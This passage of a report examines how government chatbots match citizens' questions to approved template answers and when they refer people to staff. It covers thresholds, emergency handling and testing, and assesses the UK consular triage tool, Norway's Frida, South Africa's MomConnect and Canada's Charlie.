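A threshold works best when a question could match either of two templates. Someone who writes "I've lost my passport" could need a renewal or an emergency travel document, so the model may give neither template a high score, and the service will refer the question or ask for more detail. A threshold may not catch Sarah's question about getting married in Portugal, because the template for Spain could score above it.

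*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls these cases ambiguity and novelty. It explains that many classifiers learn only to tell the listed classes apart. Such a classifier can learn to distinguish a question about Spain from one about Italy, but it doesn't measure whether a new question resembles the questions it was trained on, so its score can't show that a question is out of scope.

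The dataset of 150 intents that Rodrigues and Vas used, now known as CLINC150, was an early attempt to measure this. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. Their best classifier, BERT, chose the right intent for about 96% of in-scope questions. With a confidence threshold, it caught only 52% of out-of-scope questions. The system that caught the most, 66%, had trained on extra out-of-scope examples.

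These figures are now out of date, since Claude Haiku 4.5 caught most of the same out-of-scope questions in Rodrigues and Vas's test. But it was less accurate on in-scope questions, at 89.2% against 96.0% for their trained classifier. Their results imply that Haiku wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope questions, compared with about ten for the classifier. Haiku's results may also be inflated, because the dataset has been public since 2019 and the model could have seen it in training.

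Other results are less encouraging. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 LLMs on questions they should have declined to answer, such as those that lacked necessary information or rested on a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often represent internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to decline. Both studies are more than a year old and neither tested choosing from a list of templates, so they give a public body reason to test its own model but don't predict how that model will perform.

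*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* found that every LLM it tested got better at spotting out-of-scope questions when the list of possible intents was shorter. This is another argument for using a search to pick a few candidate templates before an LLM chooses one.

As a separate check after the match, the service can also give a model the question and the full template and ask whether the text answers the question. Hendrickx and colleagues describe combining several checks so that the system rejects a case if any of them does. Suppose each of two checks misses 20% of out-of-scope questions and wrongly rejects 5% of covered ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will miss only 4% of out-of-scope questions but reject almost 10% of covered ones. Two prompts to the same model will probably lead to many of the same mistakes, so the improvement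 will be smaller.

### Emergencies and distress

Some people should reach a member of staff however well a template matches their message. For example, a parent might write, "My son was arrested in Bangkok last night and I can't get hold of him." A template on arrests abroad might score 0.98, and it might even be the right template. But the score only measures how well the text fits the question, not whether the son is in danger or whether the parent is in any state to read a page of guidance.

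Chow's rule supports the same conclusion. If a mistake could kill someone, W might be 10,000, and with R = 2 the threshold would be 0.9998. No public body could realistically show that its service is right that often. Always referring these cases to a person, without calculating a threshold, is simpler and safer.

That route needs its own staff or a phone line that is always open. In the ordinary queue, even a correct referral may go unread until Monday, which is too late for someone who needs help on Saturday night.

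The most dependable way to offer urgent help is to show the emergency number and a button for reaching a person before anyone types anything, because this doesn't rely on software to recognise an emergency. The service can then check each message for signs of danger or distress before it searches for a template. A list of words such as "arrested" and "assaulted" will catch some cases, but it will miss "I don't think I can keep myself safe tonight". A model can catch more if developers set it to refer people to staff whenever there is reasonable doubt. It will also flag some harmless questions, such as one about the fee for an emergency travel document, but those mistakes are minor.

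Stanley and Lettie justify this kind of layering with the "Swiss cheese model" from safety research. Every safeguard has gaps, like the holes in a slice of cheese, but the gaps are less likely to line up when several safeguards are used together. One safeguard could be an approved text that gives the emergency number at once while the service alerts staff. Their catalogue lists sensible precautions, but they compiled it from literature searches and interviews, so it doesn't show how many emergencies each precaution would catch.

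### When the queue fills up

Suppose a service refers 40,000 questions a year to staff who can answer 45,000. In an ordinary week, staff keep up. Then referrals rise by 20%, to 48,000. If the increase is spread evenly over the year, 3,000 people will be waiting at the end of it, and a new question will wait more than three weeks for an answer.

A sudden surge is much worse. If all 8,000 extra questions arrive in one month, perhaps because an airline has collapsed, someone who writes at the end of that month will wait about two months. Staff can answer only 5,000 extra questions a year, so they will need about 19 months to clear the backlog.

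A stricter threshold can cause the same overload with no increase in enquiries. The invented service with 1,000 questions referred 27.5% of them. At that rate, about 145,000 enquiries a year produce 40,000 referrals. If officials tightened the threshold so that the service referred 33%, staff would get 48,000 referrals. Officials therefore have to set the threshold and the staffing together.

Saketos and colleagues worked out how a threshold should change with the length of a queue. In their version of Chow's rule, R is the full penalty for adding one more question to the queue, including the delay it causes to others. As the backlog grows, this penalty rises and the threshold falls. When the queue reaches its maximum length, the system can't refer anything and sends every answer itself. They tested their algorithm on medical exam questions and found that taking the queue into account made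 a large difference when the experts fell behind, but no difference when they could deal with each question before the next arrived.

This minimises total cost if the costs and probabilities are right, but a public body shouldn't let software apply it automatically during a crisis. People ask new questions in a crisis, so the templates are less likely to cover them and past calibration is less reliable. Lowering the threshold could send many wrong answers to people in trouble. The service could lower it for low-risk questions only, and tell everyone else how long they will have to wait.

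Writing a new template is often better, because many people affected by the same event will ask the same question. If one new template correctly answered 5,000 of the 8,000 extra questions, staff would receive 43,000 referrals that year, which is within their capacity.

### What to pass to staff

A referral saves time only if the member of staff can continue from where the software stopped. When the service refers Sarah's question about her wedding, the official should get her original message as well as the rewritten question, since the rewrite may have left something out. The official also needs her contact details and any name or passport number that the service removed before it used the LLM.

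The handover should record what has already happened. Sarah has received the template on emergency travel documents and turned down "Getting married in Spain". Without that record, an official might send her the page on marriage in Spain again. The handover should also clearly show her flight on Friday and her wedding in June, so that staff can judge which part of her enquiry is urgent.

It helps to record why the service referred a question. No template may have fitted, two templates may have scored about the same, a safety check may have flagged the message, or the user may have asked for a person. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a system that rejects any case that fails a check doesn't by itself show the true reason, so developers have to record the result of each check. The service might also pass on the templates it considered. That could save staff time, but it could lead them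 to accept a poor suggestion, as can happen when they check AI drafts.

The service should also tell Sarah that a person will reply, roughly when, and what to do if her situation becomes urgent before then.

After replying, the official can record which template would have been right, or that none exists. This takes a few seconds and gives developers new questions for checking calibration. It also shows which missing templates are worth writing, such as one on getting married in Portugal if forty people a month ask about it.

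### How to test the decision

A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because a service can make different mistakes that harm different people. Testers should label each test question with its correct outcome, either a particular template or a referral, and report at least three error rates.

| Error | What the service did | Rate to report |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong match | Sent the wrong template when a correct one existed | Share of answered questions that have a correct template |
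| Missed referral | Answered a question that should have gone to staff | Share of questions that should have gone to staff |
| Needless referral | Referred a question that a template would have answered | Share of questions that have a correct template |

Larson and colleagues cared more about missed out-of-scope questions than about needless rejections, because a missed question gets a completely wrong response, while a needless rejection only prompts the user to try again. In a service with human referral, a needless rejection also takes up staff time, so testers should report both kinds of error.

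These rates change with the threshold. A service could look extremely accurate by answering only its easiest questions. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the accuracy–reject curve, a graph that shows how accurate the answers are at each rate of referral. Officials can use it to see how many extra referrals they would need for a given improvement in accuracy, and then judge whether they have the staff to handle them.

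The test set should begin with a random sample of real enquiries, in people's own words and with their spelling mistakes. It also needs plenty of out-of-scope questions, including near misses like Sarah's. Staff who know the templates well have to check each of these questions, because when Larson and colleagues asked people for questions on topics outside the system's scope, only about 69% of the results were out of scope.

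Testers should collect urgent messages separately and report the result for them on its own line. If one enquiry in 500 is urgent, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about two, and a service could miss both and still score 99.8% overall.

The test questions also have to be new to the service. Larson and colleagues kept each contributor's in-scope questions together in one part of the dataset, so that similar wordings wouldn't appear in both training and testing. Developers who adjust a threshold using the test questions need a fresh set to find out how well it works.

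Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the true error rate is e, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence, which is approximately

e ≈ 3/n

If a service correctly refers all 300 urgent messages in a test, it could still miss about 1% of them in use, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. With 2,000 urgent messages a year, that would be about 20 missed messages. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 urgent messages without a miss, and showing that the service meets the 0.9998 threshold would take about 15,000. One miss in 300 raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

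The calculation assumes that the test messages are independent and resemble the ones people will send. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten emergencies are much weaker evidence, because a service that recognises one version will probably recognise most of the others.

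## What happened when the UK Foreign Office used approved templates?

British embassies and consulates used to publish their email addresses on GOV.UK, and most people who wrote to them needed a different government service. *Email Triage* (Cartwright, 2016) describes the result from inside the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, the FCDO's predecessor. Everyone who wrote received a very long automatic reply listing the ten things people usually wanted, and anyone who still needed help had to write again with a flag in the subject line. Staff spent a lot of time redirecting people to GOV.UK and risked missing an email from someone in hospital or under arrest.

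The office planned a one-month test in one country. It would replace the email address with a link to a page about visas, passports, marriage and other common subjects. The address would appear at the bottom of that page. A web form would probably follow, and later perhaps a question-and-answer tool with a separate form for urgent cases. Cartwright expected that form to be hard to word, because people with a visa problem may also think they need urgent assistance.

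When the Foreign Office turned to an LLM, it was receiving nearly half a million enquiries a year, around 100,000 of them in writing. These figures come from *Lessons learned* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament. People struggled to find what they needed among 1,500 GOV.UK pages, so they called the consular contact centre. Sykes, whose company built the new service, adds that people often couldn't tell whether what they had read applied to them. The department wanted contact-centre staff to spend more time on emergencies.

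### Why the department gave up generated answers

The work was under way by March 2024, when the supplier, Caution Your Blast, advertised a webinar called *Lessons learnt from building AI-enabled government services* (2024). In one talk, David Gerouville-Farrell, who led the AI design, was to explain "why you might want to use ChatGPT without the chat". He later told Cavanaugh that the team worried about hallucinations and manipulation, and also that a ChatGPT-style interface on the FCDO's website could lead citizens into harm.

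The Central Digital and Data Office, which then oversaw digital work across government, had issued ten rules for generative AI that January. Gerouville-Farrell said its officials asked the team hard questions and hosted sessions where the team showed its work.

The FCDO probably lost less by not using an LLM to write its answers than many other services would. The department told the National Audit Office that people now immediately get "the same responses" that used to take about two days. This suggests that staff were already answering many emails with standard text. If so, the LLM took over choosing the text, and people did not lose individually written replies.

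The NAO contrasts the templates with a riskier design, in which a model searches the internet and then writes a reply. That comparison favours templates, because it leaves out models that write replies from official pages alone.

### How the consular service works

The government calls the consular service Consular Digital Triage. It is on the "Contact FCDO" page, and Sykes counts 215 embassy pages that offer it. The service matches a question to a stored answer. Cavanaugh calls it "Correspondence Triage", which is also the name of a different tool that the FCDO uses to sort letters to ministers and other correspondence for its staff.

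Contact-centre staff curate the templates, which is sensible because they know what people ask and which replies lead to further questions. This also creates work, and the department told the National Audit Office that it now needs people who can manage an AI tool and develop content for it.

The department chose a previous-generation AI tool, which it considered cost-effective and good enough. An older model may write clumsily or get facts wrong, but this matters little because users never see its writing. A more serious risk is that it may be worse at recognising when no template answers a question. The NAO doesn't report how often the tool makes this mistake.

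In emergencies and sensitive cases, the service gives people a phone number and advises them to call. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Diplomatic Service* (2025), the consular team takes calls around the clock and aims to answer them within two minutes.

The service also tells people when their question is outside the Foreign Office's remit, which deals with the problem Cartwright described. A template that sends visa applicants to the right department answers their question correctly, even though the Foreign Office can't issue the visa.

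Sykes writes that the team "tested every pathway" and did not train the system on users' interactions. But testers can't try every wording a worried person might use, so even thorough testing of the pathways misses some wrong matches.

In December 2024 the government published a transparency record for the tool, "Consular Digital Triage - Written Enquiries LLM", which was announced in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *New records detail how AI helps government make quick, accurate decisions* (2024). Central government bodies must publish such a record for any algorithmic tool that deals directly with citizens, with narrow exemptions. The records describe the technology and how the body manages its risks. The NAO doesn't name the model or give the number of templates, so the record is the natural place to look for details of the model and its testing.

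The same announcement says that trained staff still make the final decision when civil servants use these tools to decide more quickly. This doesn't describe the consular service well. Staff approve the text in advance, but the reply arrives within seconds, so no official can check whether it suits the person who receives it.

Accounts of the tool's status differ too. In a January 2025 answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, a minister said the department was "trialling an AI agent" for written consular enquiries. Sykes said that April that the service was live worldwide, and in June the NAO said the department had decided to pilot a tool. These descriptions may all be accurate, since a pilot can be open to the public everywhere.

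### Did written enquiries fall by 60% or by 80%?

The department and its supplier both report a large fall in written enquiries, but their figures differ.

| | The department's account, in the National Audit Office report | The supplier's side |
|---|---|---|
| Written enquiries | Down 60%, or more than 50,000 a year | Down 80% in three months (Sykes) |
| Phone calls | No increase | Down by up to 50% (Sykes) |
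| Complaints | No increase | No figure |
| Earlier reply time | About two days | Ten days (Cavanaugh) |

The two figures for written enquiries may cover different periods. Sykes doesn't say which three months he means or what he compares them with. Consular work is seasonal, so comparing a quiet winter with a busy summer would exaggerate the effect. The department's figure is annual, so it is the better guide.

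The two figures may also measure different things. CYB's *Digital service innovation*, a product page available in an unofficial copy, says that the product behind the service automates answers for "typically 80% of inbound queries". Staff would receive 80% fewer enquiries only if nobody who got an automatic answer contacted them afterwards. Suppose 100,000 people write, 80,000 get a template, and a quarter of those contact staff anyway. Staff would then receive 40,000 enquiries, 20,000 from this group and 20,000 from people who got no template, which is a fall of 60%. Both figures could therefore be right, though nobody has confirmed that this explains the gap.

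The claims about calls are harder to reconcile. "Up to 50%" gives only the largest fall, which might have occurred in one country or one week. If most of the other 400,000 enquiries a year were phone calls, halving them would have cut about 200,000 calls a year, several times the reduction in written enquiries. The department would surely have told the NAO about a reduction that large, but it reported only that calls had not increased.

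LBC's *Duck pâté, blonde highlights and missing cars* (2026) reports that the FCDO received more than 328,000 enquiries and requests for help between June 2025 and May 2026, about a third below the earlier figure of half a million. It's unclear whether the tool caused the drop, because the department may have counted differently, and LBC doesn't mention the tool or say whether the total includes questions that it answered.

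Cavanaugh writes of the "potential" to cut a reply from ten days to five seconds, while the department gave the NAO an earlier reply time of around two days. The two earlier figures may differ because one is a typical wait and the other a long one. Either way, someone who gets the right template waits much less. A wrong template arrives just as quickly, and people referred to staff still have to wait for a person.

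### What the supplier's accuracy figures measure

In the first of two early results, Gerouville-Farrell told Cavanaugh that the AI had suggested the correct answer 95% of the time. This figure covers only people who received a suggestion and then spoke to contact-centre staff.

It therefore leaves out everyone who received a template and left. Some of them had their answer, but others may have given up or believed a wrong answer that looked right. This last group matters most for safety, and its members have no reason to contact staff until something goes wrong.

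The 95% figure is weak evidence of how accurate the service is as a whole. Suppose, hypothetically, that it sends 10,000 templates, and 1,000 of the recipients then contact staff, who find that 950 had the right one. Nobody checks the other 9,000. If 2% of those are wrong, the service is right 97.7% of the time. If 10% are wrong, it is right 90.5% of the time, and 900 people have left with a wrong answer. The reported figure would be 95% in both cases.

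The true accuracy could well be above 95%, since people who get a useless answer have more reason to contact staff than people who get a good one. But it could be below 95% if enough wrong answers are plausible enough to satisfy the reader. Only a random check of the answers would show how many are.

The figure also implies that almost everyone in this group still wanted to speak to a person after receiving the correct answer. They may not have understood the text, trusted it, or been able to act on it. For example, someone whose passport has been stolen might read an accurate page about emergency travel documents and still need help paying for one because the thief also took their bank card.

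The second result was that 85% to 95% of people who used the service left through a "conversion", such as clicking a recommended link. In online marketing, a conversion is an action that the website's owner wants visitors to take. Unlike a purchase in a shop, a click on a consular page is only a step towards what the visitor came for. If Sarah, the invented traveller with a stolen passport and a flight on Friday, clicked a link to the ordinary passport renewal page, her click would count as a conversion, but she might still miss her flight.

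The rate also leaves out anyone who saw the tool and called instead of typing a question. People who distrust chatbots or find it hard to write in English are probably more common in that group.

### The claim of 100% accuracy

CYB says on its product page that its system, Librian, gives answers that are "100% accurate, safe, and trustworthy", and that these responses "100% reflect signed off policy". The claim about policy is plausible, because the software sends text that officials have approved. However, a response could reflect policy and still not answer the question, for example if someone who asked about an arrest received the page on lost luggage.

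"100% accurate" does not mean that people always got the right answer to their question, though most readers will take it that way. In the supplier's own early result, 5% of the people in that group had received a wrong suggestion.

Caution Your Blast (CYB) has a commercial interest in these numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence Services*, its listing on a government marketplace, the company presents itself as the builder of the UK government's first public-facing LLM service and advertises "significant reduction in contact centre inbound enquiries" as a benefit. It charges £650 to £1,400 per unit per day. Its figures may still be accurate, but a buyer should ask for the data behind them.

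The product page also cites the NAO report, the transparency record and an entry in the government's AI library as recognition of the project. None of these is an independent test. Government bodies publish their own transparency records, and the NAO lists a "workshop and follow-up discussion" as the source of its consular example and introduces the results with "FCDO says". By contrast, an example about illegal drugs in the same report draws on the NAO's own published study. The NAO was collecting lessons for other departments and did not audit the consular figures.

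### Did people get the help they needed?

The fall in written enquiries measures deflection, meaning a drop in contacts that reach staff, whether or not users' problems were solved. Someone who gives up lowers the count as much as someone who finds the right form.

Some of this deflection probably helped both enquirers and staff. The department told the National Audit Office that staff now receive fewer written enquiries about visas and passports, and fewer that other organisations should handle. Someone who wrongly asks an embassy about a visa is better off being redirected immediately than after two days, and staff no longer have to send the redirection themselves.

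Calls and complaints did not rise, which is also useful evidence. If the tool had left most people without help, many of them would presumably have called. But a smaller failure would be hard to detect. If 60,000 people a year no longer write to staff and one in ten of them calls instead, that would add 6,000 calls. This would be a 1.5% increase if the department takes around 400,000 calls a year, and an ordinary change in holiday travel could hide it. Complaints, like the thumbs-down clicks on New York's chatbot, are an even weaker signal.

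It's also unclear how much of the fall came from the LLM. In the NAO's next example, one type of enquiry to the same department also fell by 60%, without any AI. Officials were receiving 350 enquiries a month about whether witnesses abroad could give evidence to UK tribunals. They asked 197 countries whether they objected to this and published a list of the replies, which also named the countries that hadn't responded. Enquiries fell to 140 a month.

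The two cases differ a great deal, since one list can settle a single question, while consular enquiries cover hundreds of subjects. Still, clearer information can reduce enquiries without a language model, and so can any extra step before the contact form. To separate these effects, the department could randomly show visitors either the AI tool or a well-designed page of links, then ask both groups a week later whether they had solved their problem. The answers would show whether the tool helps people or only reduces enquiries.

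The financial case has the same gap. Sykes expects the service to save the FCDO millions over five years, but he doesn't show the calculation. A full calculation would subtract the cost of maintaining the templates and remedying the harm from wrong answers. Some of that harm would fall on travellers and wouldn't appear in the department's accounts.

### The service in 2026

Consular Digital Triage seems to have remained in use. The government's AI library still listed it in July 2026, according to an archived copy of its *Site map*, although a listing doesn't prove that the service was running.

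The previous month, a minister had said that Microsoft Copilot was the only generative AI tool cleared for use within the department, according to Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026). She was answering a question about the chatbots that people there use in their official duties, so her reply probably didn't concern a public service that sends approved text.

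No independent evaluation of the consular tool appears to have been published by early November 2026. The closest evidence is in UK Parliament's *Diplomatic Service* (2026), where a minister reported that 88% of people who accessed consular and crisis support in 2025/26 were satisfied with it. The figure covers everything from lost passports to evacuations, and the minister gave no separate result for the AI tool. It may also exclude people who read a template and left, since the department might not count them as having accessed support.

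The supplier may change as well. In *Consular Digital and Data Delivery Partner* (31 December 2025), FCDO announced further talks with potential suppliers and a revised timeline for choosing a company to deliver its consular digital work. If a new supplier replaces the triage tool's model, the early accuracy results will no longer apply, and the department will have to test the matching again.

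## How have fixed answers performed in other public services?

Other public bodies have been sending fixed replies for longer than the UK's consular service, and some have published better evidence. Norway's welfare agency asked users whether they got an answer, and later made its chatbot much harder to find, which let an analyst measure its effect. Researchers in South Africa counted the complaints to a maternity helpdesk that a piece of software would have missed. Canada's federal auditors tested the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, and also examined the agency's phone service, which helps to show what the chatbot could and couldn't handle.

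### Norway's Frida

The Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration (Nav) handles unemployment benefit, sick pay and other support. In 2018 its contact centre launched a chatbot called Frida to reduce phone calls and direct people who needed more help to staff. Frida compares a question with answers that the contact centre has written in advance (McVey, 2025, *Chatboten Frida og utvikling i kanalbruk hos Nav*). It gives only general information, so someone who wants to know why their own payment is late has to ask an adviser by phone, in writing or by online chat. People can reach the adviser chat only through Frida.

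The pandemic was Frida's first big test. In March 2020, mass layoffs pushed the average wait on Nav's phone lines from 9 minutes to 25 within a week. People used Frida 881,000 times in 2020, up from 120,000 in 2019. Slides from NTNU (2022), a Norwegian university, quote Nav as claiming that on the worst days Frida handled as many enquiries as 220 advisers could.

That claim counts enquiries handled, whether or not people got an answer. Nav surveys people after they make contact, and in 2021 only 32% of Frida's users said they had got an answer, compared with 89% of callers. If the same shares applied on those worst days, Frida answered about as many questions as 80 advisers would have. That is still a lot of help in an emergency, but far less than 220 advisers would have given.

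| Channel | Contacts in 2021 | Users who said they got an answer, 2021 | Jump in monthly use when Nav hid Frida's icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 3,400,000 | 89% | +7,837 (not significant) |
| Written messages | 950,000 | 75% | +5,533 (not significant) |
| Chat with an adviser | 233,000 | 83% | −6,470 |
| Frida | 1,000,000 | 32% | −50,779 |
| Website search | Not given | Not given | +70,725 |

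The share of surveyed users who said they got an answer from Frida rose to 38% in 2023, though the figures for that year are incomplete. The survey may somewhat understate Frida's performance, because people who wanted an adviser had to go through Frida first. If all 233,000 adviser chats in 2021 began with Frida and none of those users said it had answered them, the share among everyone else was about 42%. The survey could also overstate Frida's performance, since people who believed a wrong answer would have said they got an answer.

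The last column of the table comes from a change that Nav made for other reasons. From late September 2020, a Frida icon appeared on every page of Nav's website. In late June 2022 Nav removed it, because demand had fallen and the chatbot had accessibility faults to fix, and left only links on a few pages. If Frida had been preventing calls, calls should then have gone up. McVey, who works for Nav, tested this by fitting the following model to 51 months of data for each channel:

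Y = b₀ + b₁T + b₂D + b₃P + e

Y is the number of contacts in a month, and T counts the months from the start. D is 0 while the icon was visible and 1 afterwards, P counts the months since its removal, and e is the remaining variation. b₂ measures the sudden jump in contacts when the icon disappeared, separately from any existing trend.

Use of Frida halved and use of the website's search engine more than doubled, but neither calls nor written messages rose significantly. McVey concludes that people used the chatbot and the search engine for similar purposes. He thinks Frida did little to reduce calls because many callers want to know about their own case.

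The finding on calls is uncertain. The estimated jump was 7,837 calls a month, and the p-value of 0.647 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 26,000 fewer calls to 42,000 more. If a third of the lost Frida conversations had each been saving a call, calls would have risen by about 17,000 a month. That is well within the interval, so the data can't rule out that Frida was preventing about 6% of calls. There was also no control group, so something else that happened that summer could have hidden a rise.

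Contacts with Nav's staff fell from 5.2 million in 2019 to 4 million in 2024, and they kept falling at about the same pace after Nav hid the chatbot's icon. This suggests that a fall in contacts is not always due to a chatbot. McVey thinks the more likely causes are new online applications, text messages about the progress of a case, and better web pages.

Hiding the icon did affect one staffed channel, reducing chats with advisers by about a quarter, apparently because people who no longer found Frida didn't find the adviser chat either. Vassilakopoulou, Haug and colleagues (2023), in *Developing human/AI interactions for chat-based customer services*, had worked with the agency's service staff on what a chatbot could do for them and on the potential for "hybrid human/AI service teams". One lesson of that approach is to judge a chatbot together with the staff behind it. A count of the questions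 Frida answered by itself leaves out the people it brought to advisers, who answered more than 80% of them.

Frida was still in use at the end of 2024 and had 617,000 conversations that year. The average call to Nav had lengthened from 5 minutes in 2019 to 7, possibly because people now deal with simple matters online and call about harder ones.

### South Africa's MomConnect

MomConnect is the South African health department's messaging service for pregnant women and new mothers. In August 2014 the department opened a helpdesk for it, where nurses answered questions and complaints sent by text message. The nurses chose from 114 standard replies, a task other services give to software, and wrote their own when none fitted.

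*Optimising mHealth helpdesk responsiveness in South Africa* (Engelhard and colleagues, 2018) scored the replies to 481 randomly chosen messages and found that 81% were satisfactory, 17% were incomplete or inappropriate, and 2% were wrong. Half of the replies took more than four hours. These results give a rough baseline for a small, busy team using a list of approved replies and no AI.

The helpdesk handled the most serious messages no better than the rest. A keyword search and a check of the labelled complaints found 32 reports of mistreatment at health facilities among 65,768 messages. One woman wrote, "I was mistreated before, during and after delivering my baby". Like most of the others, she received a standard reply thanking her and promising to log the complaint. In three cases the helpdesk sent the woman back to the clinic she was complaining about. The median wait for a reply to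 these reports was about 13 hours, compared with about 4 for ordinary messages, though with so few reports the difference could be due to chance.

Engelhard and colleagues then tested whether software could sort the messages. They used naive Bayes, a simple method that looks at which words a message contains and ignores their order. It picks the label with the highest value of

P(label) × P(word₁ | label) × P(word₂ | label) × …

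P(label) is how common the label is, and the other terms are how often each word appears in messages with that label. The software gave 85.4% of the test messages the same label as staff had, but labelling every message "question" would have matched the staff labels 82.4% of the time.

Of the 72 messages that staff had labelled as complaints, the software caught 14 and missed 58 (81%). This is partly because the full set contained about 137 questions for every complaint. Under the formula, the software chooses "complaint" only if the words in a message are about 137 times as likely in a complaint as in a question, so it misses angry messages written in ordinary words.

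Engelhard and colleagues argue that missing a complaint is no worse than the existing system, which flagged nothing, and that avoiding false alarms matters more when staff are overloaded. Their argument is reasonable as long as staff still read every message. But in a service that sends automatic replies to everything it doesn't flag, those 58 people would receive a template about something else, and no one would read what they wrote.

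MomConnect later adopted automatic replies. When it moved to WhatsApp, the helpdesk began to receive more than 1,000 questions a day, according to Reach Digital Health's *The Power of Dialogue*. Reach, which works on MomConnect with the health department, and the non-profit IDinsight built a service called Ask-a-Question to handle them. Health professionals vetted, and the government approved, a set of short texts called content cards on the most common questions. The software finds the five cards that best fit a question and returns their exact wording.

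Returning five cards makes it more likely that the user receives the right text, but she has to read several and recognise which one applies. Ravinutala (2024), who was IDinsight's chief data scientist, claims in *Why "Ask A Question"?* that the design guarantees "zero hallucinations and no misleading responses". The first promise no longer holds if an organisation switches on the software's optional LLM-written summaries. The second, like the UK supplier's claim of 100% accuracy, is too strong because an accurate card on normal tiredness in pregnancy could reassure a woman whose symptoms are dangerous.

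Early matching was poor. IDinsight's *How we are using natural language processing to strengthen health information sharing* reports that in a pilot the right answer was among the top five only about 65% of the time. Reach Digital Health now reports a matching rate of 83%, but doesn't say whether this also counts any right answer in the top five. It reports more than 880,000 questions handled by 2025. If the 83% rate applied to all of them, about 150,000 would not have received the right text.

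Reach also reports 85% accuracy in detecting urgent messages, which go straight to the helpdesk, and says about 100,000 urgent queries had needed a person by May 2025. It doesn't publish the share of urgent messages that the software missed, and that share can't be worked out from the 85%. *AI Powered Personalisation at Scale*, a conference abstract on the same service, counts just over 600,000 questions by May 2025, fewer than Reach does. If 100,000 questions really were urgent, software that never flagged anything would have been right 83% of the time on the abstract's total and 89% of the time on Reach's. An accuracy of 85% could therefore come from software that catches most urgent messages but raises many false alarms, or from software that misses most urgent messages.

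Zhao and Samey describe in *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare* how IDinsight tried to build a better detector of danger signs in mothers' messages. The model receives a message and a list of danger signs, such as vaginal bleeding, trouble breathing or a baby that moves less. It returns the sign that fits best, a probability and a reason. Because real messages are sensitive, the team trained a small model on about 12,000 messages generated by another LLM. On a test of 3,000 messages, it beat GPT-3.5-Turbo but did worse than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, all of which are now old models.

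The training method probably made hard cases harder for the model. A second LLM had checked each invented message and discarded any that didn't clearly match its danger sign, so the model learned mostly from obvious examples. The team found that several of the model's mistakes involved ambiguous messages of the kind a human operator would have to judge on the spot.

The published example list of danger signs includes only physical symptoms in the mother or baby, so a report that a nurse hit a patient would count as "not urgent". The live service may use a longer list. If it doesn't, it would miss the messages that Engelhard and colleagues most wanted to find.

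More than 5.2 million people have used MomConnect since 2014, according to Paris Peace Forum's *Beyond Birth* (2026). The service still has staff. ITU's *MomConnect*, an entry for a 2026 prize, describes a human-operated helpdesk with AI triage and health information in 11 languages. Reach gives only one figure for matching questions to answers across all the languages, so it's unclear whether a question in isiZulu gets the right answer as often as one in English.

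### Canada's Charlie

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada chose six test questions, two each on individual tax, benefits and business tax. The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, scored two out of six, while other AI tools scored five. Auditor General Karen Hogan later told MPs that Charlie struggled with business tax because it contained only general information on personal income tax, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

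Coverage could therefore explain much of the result. Charlie may have answered both questions on individual tax correctly and failed on the four it had no suitable text for, but the audit doesn't show which two it got right. It also doesn't show whether Charlie gave wrong information on the other four or only failed to help. For the business questions, a referral would have been correct, even though the audit would have scored it as a failure.

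If Charlie and the other tools were equally accurate, a gap this large would still appear by chance in about a quarter of tests this small. The auditors don't name the other tools or explain why several of them share one score. Still, their result is consistent with the agency's own testing. iPhone in Canada reports that Charlie met an internal accuracy threshold of 70%, which would allow up to 30% of its answers to be wrong.

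Despite this, people had asked Charlie more than 18 million questions by late 2025, at a cost of C$18 million, or about C$1 each. That would be cheap for a correct answer, but a wrong answer about tax can cost the user much more and may also lead to a phone call that the agency has to pay for.

People making those calls struggled to reach an agent. In the 2024–25 financial year, callers who chose to speak to an agent waited 31 minutes on average, and only 18% got through within 15 minutes. The phone system also sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering an agent. The agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but it surveyed callers from fewer than 2% of answered calls and nobody who failed to reach an agent.

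Charlie couldn't have reduced calls to agents much, for the same reason as Frida. Only about 20% of the calls that agents answered were general questions. The rest concerned the caller's own account, which Charlie can't see. Agents answered just over 10 million calls that year, so even a chatbot that answered every general question perfectly would have left them with about 8 million.

Agents were also much better at questions about a caller's own account, which Charlie couldn't answer. In a sample of recorded calls about individual tax, the auditors judged 93% of answers to these questions accurate, compared with 50% of answers to general questions. When the auditors phoned with general questions themselves, agents gave accurate answers 56% of the time on benefits and 54% on business tax, and did far worse on individual tax. The agency had too few agents, and its chatbot had too little content,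 but these results suggest that a sensible division of work would be for a chatbot with enough content to handle general rules and for agents to handle accounts.

The Canada Revenue Agency has since changed the design of its chatbot, Charlie, instead of writing more scripts. In a briefing for a parliamentary committee, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the agency promised that its generative chatbot would cover more than 18,000 web pages by early November, up from 6,000. Charlie became a generative chatbot that month. Experts interviewed by CFJC Today had called it risky for the agency to turn to AI when its own staff struggled to give accurate information.

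The agency claims the new version was about 90% accurate in tests before its release. It also says it can't confirm the accuracy in real use without reviewing every interaction, iPhone in Canada reports. But it could estimate the accuracy from a random sample. If tax specialists checked 400 randomly chosen conversations and found 90% accurate, the true figure would very probably be within three percentage points of that. The agency reviewed more than 132,000 recorded phone calls in 2024–25, so it could check a few hundred chats.

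### Why some services did better

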